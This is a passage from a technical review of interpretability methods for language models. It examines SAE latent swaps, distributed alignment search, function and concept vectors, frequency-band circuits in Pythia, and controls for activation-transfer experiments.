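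Dividing by the number of shared latents also means that latents that do nothing lower the score. If ten latents cause a total disruption of 0.2, the score is 0.02, and adding ten inert ones lowers it to 0.01. In the layers with a shared fraction below 15%, the second SAE roughly doubled the number of shared latents, so disruption per latent fell slightly even though total disruption rose from 0.20 to 0.30. In Gemma, the number of shared latents hardly changed while total disruption more than doubled, so the division doesn't explain its failure.

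### Equal, equivalent or inert

A swap can be harmless for three reasons. The two solutions may have nearly equal values for the shared latents, so the swap barely changes the activation. The values may differ but affect later layers in the same way. Or these latents may not affect later layers at all, in which case any value would be harmless.

Only the first two support the claim that the languages share something the model uses. To tell them apart, researchers should report the length of the change the swap makes, $\big\|\sum_{j \in S} (f_{\text{src},j} - f_{\text{tgt},j})\, d_j\big\|$. If it is close to zero, the shared latents are about equally active in both solutions, so the swap hasn't tested whether different values would be interchangeable.

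We need an ablation to rule out the third reason. Suppose swapping the shared latents gives a KL divergence of 0.05. If setting them all to zero gives 1.0, the latents matter and their values are close to interchangeable. If setting them to zero also gives 0.05, we learn very little from the swap's small effect. The ablation should remove all the shared latents at once, because if two latents do the same job, removing only one may have little effect. Setting them to their average values is also useful, since zero may be an unnatural value for a latent that is nearly always on.

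Bogdanov and Huang don't report an ablation, but one of their controls partly tests whether the shared latents affect the output. They kept the same shared latents and shuffled the donor's values among them, which should make no difference if the latents are inert. In layer 21 of Gemma, shuffling raised the disruption per latent from 0.0088 to 0.0645, so these latents can affect the output. In layer 3 of Phi, it raised the disruption only from 0.0061 to 0.0063.

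The shuffled values were more disruptive in 13 of 14 comparisons, the 93% pass rate in the paper. The 14 comparisons are seven layers with two SAEs each, not individual pairs of solutions. The Phi result counts as a pass despite the tiny difference. Shuffling can also give a latent a value far outside its normal range, so even a large effect doesn't show that the latent matters at the values it normally takes.

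Latents can pass both tests and still have little to do with maths. Bogdanov and Huang looked at the latents that coincided most consistently across languages. Most fire on the full stop or colon just before the final answer. Others fire on the verb that introduces the answer ("ist" in German, "es" in Spanish) or on the words that open a step. A model may well use these latents to detect that an answer is coming. They may be fully interchangeable between languages, but they would be just as interchangeable between two unrelated problems.

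### When unrelated problems overlap by 90%

To check whether the shared latents carry any information about the particular problem, Bogdanov and Huang repeated the swap with a donor solution to a different problem. This donor was more disruptive than the matching one in 12 of 14 comparisons.

The 14 comparisons should not all count equally. Seven use the second SAE, whose training explicitly rewarded telling problems apart, and it passed all seven. The ordinary SAE passed five of seven, but if each result were a coin flip, it would pass at least five 23% of the time. Some passes are also narrow. In layer 24 of the smaller Qwen model, the disruption per latent was 0.0081 with the matching donor and 0.0092 with the unrelated one.

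The ordinary SAE failed in Gemma, where the matching donor was slightly more disruptive than the unrelated one (0.0088 versus 0.0081). Bogdanov and Huang attribute this to Gemma's solutions sharing about 90% of their latents whether or not they solve the same problem.

The 90% strongly suggests that Gemma solves a problem in the same way in every language only if unrelated problems share much less. If they also share 90%, the overlap is a property of maths solutions in general, or perhaps of any text. One way to correct for this is to report the excess over the baseline pairs as a proportion of the largest possible excess. If solutions of the same problem shared 92% of their latents and unrelated ones 90%, the excess would be 2 points out of a possible 10, or 20%. For Llama, a shared fraction of 5% would give about 4% on this measure if unrelated problems shared only 1%.

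Part of Gemma's figure may also come from how the researchers applied the SAE. They trained it on standardised activations, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its spread. But in the swaps, where the shared fractions were also measured, they gave it raw activations, which still contain the mean, and the mean is the same for every text. In a rough model, every activation is a fixed vector of length 10 plus a varying part of length 1. With random encoder directions and a dictionary the size of Gemma's, two inputs with unrelated varying parts would still share about 85% of their top 128 latents.

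Bogdanov and Huang repeated some swaps with standardised activations. The second SAE was still better at the two Qwen layers they checked, but the result changed at one of two Llama layers and at both Phi layers. For Gemma the check produced no valid swaps, so the 90% figure remains untested on the kind of input the SAE was trained on.

### One of 22 recurring latents

The swaps change many latents at once, about 114 in Gemma, so a few of them could cause the whole effect. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested recurring latents one at a time. They followed up work by Xinwei Wu and colleagues, who had found latents in Gemma 2 that seem to make the model begin a translation.

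They looked for such latents in four settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in each of the two languages. A latent had to fire often and strongly at key points in the prompt, and removing it had to shift the model's state in a consistent direction. Twenty-two latents in Gemma 2 met these conditions in all four settings and, by coincidence, so did 22 in Gemma 3.

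Next, at the end of the prompt, they either doubled each latent's activation or removed the latent by setting its activation to zero. They scored 862 new translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. A latent that starts translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when removed. In each model, only one of the 22 did so clearly and consistently. Doubling Gemma 2's latent raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9.

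These two latents also worked outside the settings in which the researchers found them. Across 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language, doubling Gemma 2's latent always improved translation and removing it always made translation worse. The results for Gemma 3 were similar in all but one combination, though some of the gains were too small to be statistically significant. The latent seems to affect whether the model translates at all. For English to Chinese, Gemma 2 normally failed to produce a translation 36% of the time, compared with 22% when the latent was doubled and 53% when it was removed.

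The other 21 latents in each model may still have an effect. Removing one of Gemma 3's lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, more than removing any other latent did, but doubling it also lowered the score, so it matters for translation but doesn't act as a switch. Six others in Gemma 3 changed the score in the expected direction in all eight tests, mostly by less than a point. If the signs were random and independent, about one latent in 256 would do this. The figure of one in 22 therefore depends on how large an effect must be to count. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the latents they rejected might contribute jointly, which they didn't test.

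Even so, inferring a common mechanism from recurrence alone would have been wrong for most of these latents. All 22 are active in every setting, so they satisfy the same-unit reading equally well, but only one in each model has a strong effect of the predicted kind.

### Searching for a match

Nguyen and colleagues chose their latents before testing the effects. Other methods search for whatever part of the activation gives the desired result, which makes a positive result easier to get. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these, distributed alignment search, to find variables that no single neuron represents.

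Their toy example is a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons have the values

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and the output is "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. Suppose we think that the network stores the two inputs separately. We run it on (0, 1), take (1, 1) as the donor, and copy the donor's first neuron. If that neuron stored the first input, the output should become "true". But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it stays "false".

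The hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, copy the first coordinate and redo the rotation, the sum becomes 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88 and the output is "true". The network stores the inputs separately, but not along its neurons' axes.

In a larger network nobody knows the right rotation. Distributed alignment search finds one by gradient descent, keeping the network fixed and adjusting the rotation so that the network's outputs after swaps match those of the hypothesised algorithm as often as possible. In one test, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation (both equal or both unequal). The search found a subspace for each pair's equality, with an interchange intervention accuracy of up to 100%, compared with 73% for the best match along the neurons' own axes.

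To check whether the search finds something the network uses, Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks, which performed the task at chance. The search failed when the hidden layer was small, as it should. When the hidden layer was much wider than the 16-number input, its accuracy rose, because a wide random network contains more accidental structure for the search to exploit. This is a reason for caution with language models, whose layers have thousands of dimensions.

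The problem becomes much worse if the search can use more than rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can perfectly align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. A flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. If every input has its own activation, the map can assign to each activation the value the hypothesised variable should have for that input. If every output has some activation that produces it, the map can send each combination created by a swap to an activation with the right output.

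The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but in the experiments, matches also occurred with networks that couldn't. The task uses sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with untrained language models of every size tested, with almost perfect accuracy. They also aligned it with trained models too small to learn the task, though less accurately. These maps did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from their training data.

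One response is to allow only linear maps. On the same task, the accuracy of linear maps rose as the model learned the task, and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no pretrained language model was known to encode a causal variable non-linearly, so the restriction may not exclude much.

But linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but connects to nothing later in the model. Another direction controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping gender should not affect the verb, but a swap along a direction halfway between the neuron's direction and the verb direction can.

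Suppose the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for singular and positive for plural. "The man" then has the coordinates (−3, −1) and "the woman" has (3, −1). The difference is (6, 0), and its component along the halfway direction is (3, 3). Adding this to the activation for "the man" gives (0, 2), so the verb becomes plural. The swap turns a gender difference that the model never uses into a change of number. Trained models don't have this added neuron, but the researchers used linear maps to find false matches of this kind in them, on subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition.

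In this example, copying the whole activation from "the woman" easily exposes the false match. The verb stays singular because both subjects have −1 on the verb direction. The partial swap changed that value to 2, which neither sentence had.

### Running the search where it should fail

The accuracy of a learned match means little until we know how high the same search can score without a real match. Researchers should repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the model, with the same kind of map, number of dimensions and amount of training data. If the search reaches 95% on the trained model and 90% on the untrained one, the high score is mostly due to the search.

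They should also repeat it on mismatched inputs. For the maths problems, they would retrain the second SAE with each English solution paired with a German solution to a different problem. The SAE might memorise these pairings, so the comparison has to use problems left out of training. If the latents coincide and swap as well as they did with the correct pairings, they don't depend on the two solutions being to the same problem.

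An untrained model would be especially informative here because solutions in all six languages share many digits. Two solutions that both mention 29 can have similar activations before the model has learned anything about language or arithmetic. For the same reason, mismatched problems should use the same numbers where possible.

Researchers can also use an averaged donor for the swaps, as in the translation experiments. Averaging shortens the vector, so Qian and Scherrer scaled it back up to the usual length. Otherwise, a weak effect could have been due to the shortened vector.

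The best test would check for a predicted change in the answer. Suppose an English solution leads to 29 and a Spanish solution to a different problem leads to 16. If the shared latents carry the result, copying them from the Spanish run before the English solution states its answer should make the model write 16. Copying them from a Spanish solution to the same problem should leave the answer at 29. Bogdanov and Huang measured only the next-token probabilities at the end of the solution, where the model is about to begin its formatted answer, so their test would not show whether the number had changed.

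## One task, different prompts: when tests of sharing disagree

A model can do the same task in prompts that look very different. For example, it can give the opposite of "hot" after a few word pairs in English or French, or by choosing option (c) in a quiz. Antonym latents that recur across languages don't show whether the model uses the same parts to produce its answer each time. Two studies from 2026 examined those parts directly. In both, one test suggests that the prompts share something and another suggests that they don't.

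### Choosing attention heads by effect or by similarity

An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that gathers information from earlier token positions and adds a vector to the residual stream at the current one. Large models have thousands of heads. In 2024, Eric Todd and colleagues found that a few of them matter especially when a model picks up a task from solved examples in its prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) summarises the finding. If we record these heads' outputs on prompts that demonstrate a task, add them up, and add the sum to the residual stream of an unrelated prompt, the model performs the task there. The sum is a function vector. (The method doesn't work everywhere. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports no success so far with function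 vectors on Gemma 3 when the prompt contains no examples.)

A vector that can make a model give opposites on an unrelated prompt looks like a general representation of the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tests this on two Llama and two Qwen models, using seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appears in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. There are 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

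They chose heads in two ways. The first measures effect. A corrupted prompt pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", so the examples no longer demonstrate antonyms, and then asks about "clean". The researchers replace one head's output with its average over intact antonym prompts and record how much the probability of "dirty" rises:

$$\text{effect}(h) = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{output of } h \text{ replaced}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{no replacement}).$$

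Function vectors come from the heads with the largest average effect over all relations and formats.

The second way uses RSA. For each head, the researchers take the cosine similarity of its outputs on every pair of prompts. They then compute the rank correlation between these similarities and a table that has a 1 wherever two prompts have the same relation, whatever their format, and a 0 elsewhere. They call the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations a concept vector.

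A head can have a high RSA score and still be sensitive to format. Suppose a head gave identical outputs for prompts with the same relation and format, and equally dissimilar outputs for all other pairs. By my calculation it would score 0.54, compared with 1 for a head that responded only to the relation. The similarities between the resulting concept vectors are therefore better evidence than the scores used to select the heads.

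### Nearly orthogonal vectors for one relation

In Llama 3.1 70B, the concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, while the function vectors grouped by format. For the same relation, function vectors from word-pair prompts were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice prompts. The difference in answer type, a word or a letter, does not fully explain this, because multiple-choice prompts with the word itself as the answer still formed a separate group.

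The two methods also chose mostly different heads. Their top 20 lists had 0, 1, 1 and 4 heads in common in the four models. But their top 100 lists had between 6 and 39 in common, roughly three to seven times as many as two random selections would. Some of that excess is unsurprising, since both kinds of head lie at similar depths.

Near-orthogonal function vectors could still share a relation component. Function vectors from different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within one type of format. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format component of length 3 and a relation component of length 1, with different components at right angles to one another. Two relations in the same format then have a cosine of 9/10, while the same relation in two formats has a cosine of only 1/10. Opiełka and colleagues argue that orthogonality means no linear readout could find the relation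 in the same way in both formats. But in this example, projecting either format's vector onto the relation's direction gives 1. Subtracting each format's average vector before taking the cosine, as with the months, would show whether the real vectors are like this.

The researchers also took head outputs from one format and put them into corrupted prompts in another. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer in English word-pair prompts by up to 23 percentage points on average. Three of the five most effective heads in this direction were among the original top five for function vectors. Transfer into multiple-choice prompts was much weaker, at 1 or 2 points. So at least in one direction, the outputs of some heads have a similar effect across formats despite the low cosine. None of the heads used for concept vectors ranked in the top five in any of these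 tests.

### Steering "salty" towards "sweet"

Opiełka and colleagues tested whether the vectors could change an answer by using prompts that mix two tasks. One prompt gives three antonym examples, then two English-to-French translations, and then asks about "salty". Llama 3.1 70B normally continues with the French translation, assigning 49% probability to its first token and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most after the researchers added a vector for antonyms.

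| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French word pairs | "su" and "dou", +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 points |

The fragments "su" and "dou" probably begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet. The French function vector therefore encodes antonymy and also biases the model towards French, while the multiple-choice one mostly leads the model to start an answer such as "(c)". Across relations and models, function vectors usually worked better when they came from the same format as the prompt, and concept vectors changed less from one format to another.

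Concept vectors seem to strengthen a task that is already in the prompt. They had little effect on prompts without examples. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms, so the prompt evidently determined the language.

A head can influence the answer in several formats without producing similar vectors in them. Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B ranked among the ten most effective in every format, yet their outputs for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between word pairs and multiple choice. The formats share these heads on the same-unit reading, with heads as the units, but have little in common there on the geometric reading, unless a large format component in the outputs hides their similarity.

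The other conclusion, that a head can represent the relation similarly in every format without driving the answer, is less certain. The patching test replaces one head at a time. If several heads detect antonyms and later layers need the same signal from most of them, restoring one head would not change the answer even though the group affects it. The steering results don't resolve this either, because the researchers added the vectors at 10 or 15 times their natural strength. Removing all the concept-vector heads at once while the model processes an intact prompt would be a more direct test.

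### Copying common and rare words

The second study, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the task and prompt layout fixed and changes only how common the words are. It uses Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each token occurs in it. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture that follows their natural frequencies.

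The study compares circuits, meaning sets of connections between attention heads and MLP sublayers that can do the task without the rest of the network. An algorithm finds each circuit by testing connections one at a time. It replaces the signal through a connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones, and drops the connection if the prediction hardly changes. The study extracted three circuits for each of five conditions in each of five models, for a total of 75.

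The circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words tended to have more connections, and circuits from different bands had lower overlap scores than circuits from the same band.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by connections found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
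| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

The same-band column is the baseline. In Pythia-1.4B, repeating the extraction with new words from the same band gives an overlap of 0.385, only slightly more than the 0.366 between bands. Most of the difference between bands therefore also appears within a band, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that common and rare words use largely separate circuits.

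The last column also makes the bands look more separate than they are. Suppose a connection is useful for every band, but the algorithm keeps it in only 80% of extractions because the network has other routes for the same signal. It would then appear in all five conditions only 33% of the time, but in at least three 94% of the time. In the models above 70M, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

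Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the connections found for only one band help that band specifically. Adding these to the connections common to all five conditions raised accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the band itself. The remaining accuracy advantage, 0.016 to 0.029, was statistically significant, but it vanished when the researchers set the removed signals to zero instead of taking them from a corrupted prompt. This is weak evidence against specialisation, because with zeros the three largest models hardly do the task at all. A better reason to doubt specialisation is that only about 1% of the one-band connections turned up in all three extractions for their band.

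A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The circuits again differed between bands, but the connections found for one band worked almost as well on the others.

### Swapping the whole state

The researchers also copied the entire residual stream at the last position from a donor run on one band into a run on another. At the best layer, the four larger models then gave the donor's target word at least 94% of the time. Success rates for donors from another band and donors from the same band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

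What this result shows about interchangeable effect depends on the layer. In three of the five models, the best layer was the last one, where the state already contains the answer, however the run arrived at it. The results for Pythia-1B and 1.4B are more informative because their best layer is two layers before the last. Even there, a successful swap shows only that later layers can use the donor's answer, and the earlier copying may have worked differently. The circuit transfers are better evidence about the copying.

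One real difference between the bands is timing. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's state to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. By this measure, predictions settled at 78% to 90% of the model's depth for the rarest words and at 61% to 72% for common words. Comparing two runs at a single layer between those depths could therefore show different states even if both runs go on to do the same computation, as in the invented example of English and Swahili.

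### A case with two real mechanisms

Failing to find specialisation means little if the tests could not have detected it. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of each prompt indicates which rule applies. Under one rule, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the query and copies the token that followed it. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and answers from a table it memorised in training.

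Seven of the models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers checked that the two rules depend on different parts of the model. If they do, removing the attention heads from three of the four layers should disrupt copying but not the table, and removing the MLP sublayers should disrupt the table but not copying. Six of the seven models passed this check.

In those six, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, and each worked almost perfectly on new prompts for its rule. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help on the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as attention heads and MLP sublayers. It is less clear whether it would detect a partial difference in a pretrained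 model. The researchers estimate that the transfer test could easily miss an accuracy advantage smaller than about 0.01 to 0.03.

They also state that they did not test for specialisation between token positions or between features inside a component. A connection carries a whole vector, which can contain many features under superposition. Two bands could therefore use the same connection to carry different features, and the transfer test would count it as common to both. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on GPT-2-sized models and Gemma in which one head kept its role across prompt templates while carrying different signals.

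### Similar states with different predictions

In another test of geometry, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared a model's states at the same ambiguous word in two contexts, such as "mouse" for the animal and for the computer device. Their paper, *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, covers GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B.

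In all three models, the two states were furthest apart in the middle layers and closer again in the late ones. In Qwen, the median cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle layers and 0.42 in the late layers. But the next-token predictions obtained from the two states with the logit lens kept diverging. Copying a late state from one context into the other produced next-token predictions that shared about 95% of their top ten tokens with the donor context's. So the states still had very different effects even after they had become more alike by cosine similarity.

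"More alike" is relative here, since a distance of 0.42 is far from identical. The researchers also kept only pairs with clearly different predictions, which guaranteed a large difference in the last layer.

Their baseline compares a word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's late layers, the distance was 0.19 for this baseline and 0.48 for the ambiguous words. But reordered sentences contain the same words, while the ambiguous pairs often contain different ones. In some pairs, the clue also comes after the ambiguous word. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the model processes "bank" before "river", so its state at "bank" cannot reflect that clue. A better baseline would use one sense of "bank" in two different sentences, with the clue before the word each time. Scott and colleagues do show that cosine similarity can fail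 to track predictions, but how much of the distance comes from word sense remains uncertain.

### Naming the level and the test

The table sets the main results next to one another.

| Inputs compared | What they have in common | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| One relation, as word pairs and as multiple choice | Some influential heads; similar concept vectors | Function vectors nearly orthogonal |
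| Copying common and rare words | Circuits work on either; final states interchangeable | Many of the connections found |
| Copying and using a memorised table | Little beyond chance | Connections and their effects |
| One word in two senses | States closer in late layers than in middle ones | Predictions |

In most of these rows, whether the model represents the inputs in the same way depends on what we compare. For example, common and rare words share a copying mechanism if the test is whether one circuit can handle both, but not if the test is whether two extracted circuits contain the same connections.

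Even when the inputs stay the same, the score can also depend on whether a test keeps individual connections or whole components. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the five models, compared with 0.51 to 0.99 when they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved. Anyone who claims that a core "is enough for the task" therefore has to specify whether the core consists of connections or of whole components.

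### Three controls for moving a state between prompts

Even the result of a test of effect can have more than one explanation. Quirke (2026) asked in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* whether heads that seem responsible for a computation can carry it into another prompt. One case was clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B, with questions about the time some hours before or after another time. Removing five heads cut the probability of the right answer to about 15% of its former value and did much less damage to other tasks. Restoring the most important head's normal output across the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it.

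When Quirke copied this head's output from a donor addition question into a subtraction question, the donor's answer became about 3.4 times as likely. When the donor was also a subtraction question, its answer became about 3.8 times as likely, so the first result doesn't show a transfer of addition. Unrelated candidate answers also became more likely. The head evidently carried general information about the donor's prompt, which is unsurprising because it is in the first layer and receives tokens before any other layer has processed them.

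The donor that used subtraction is one of three controls, each of which rules out a different alternative explanation. Suppose we copy a state from "9 + 3" into "9 − 3" to try to transfer addition and change the answer from 6 to 12.

| Control | Example donor | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation as the recipient, in another form | "take 1 from 8" | The state carries the donor's numbers or wording |
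| Same answer, from another computation | 3 × 4 | The state carries the answer 12 |
| Same prompt | 9 − 3 itself | The copying procedure disturbs the model |

If the state copied from "take 1 from 8" boosts the answer 7 as much as the state from "9 + 3" boosts 12, the effect is not specific to addition. If the state from "3 × 4" also changes the answer to 12, the state may contain only a number. Copying a prompt's own state back into it should change nothing, so any effect indicates a fault in the procedure. Quirke also tested random changes of the same size to check whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect.

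Changing the donor's numbers would separate the operation from the answer more clearly. With 2 + 5 as the donor and 9 − 3 as the recipient, the recipient's answer should become 12 if the transferred state carries addition, and 7 if it carries the donor's answer.

None of the heads Quirke tested transferred a computation cleanly. However, Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and a failed transfer does not prove that no transferable state exists. As a check on the method, Quirke added a known function vector to Qwen prompts that left the task open, and success on a comparison task rose from 27% to 80%. The same vector never worked when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. A state may therefore carry a task but be too weak to override a competing instruction.

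The same-answer control would be useful for the copying study. The donor could be a familiar phrase whose next word the model has memorised. If swapping in the phrase's final state also makes the model output that word, the swap transfers answers in general and provides no evidence about copying.

Of the results for the seven relations, the transfer from multiple choice to word pairs most needs a control. Opiełka and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts with different answers, so the average is unlikely to carry one particular answer. But it could carry something common to all multiple-choice prompts, such as the fact that examples precede the question. Head outputs from multiple-choice questions about synonyms would test this. If they raise the probability of "dirty" after "clean" as much as outputs from antonym questions do, what the two formats share at those heads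 isn't antonymy.
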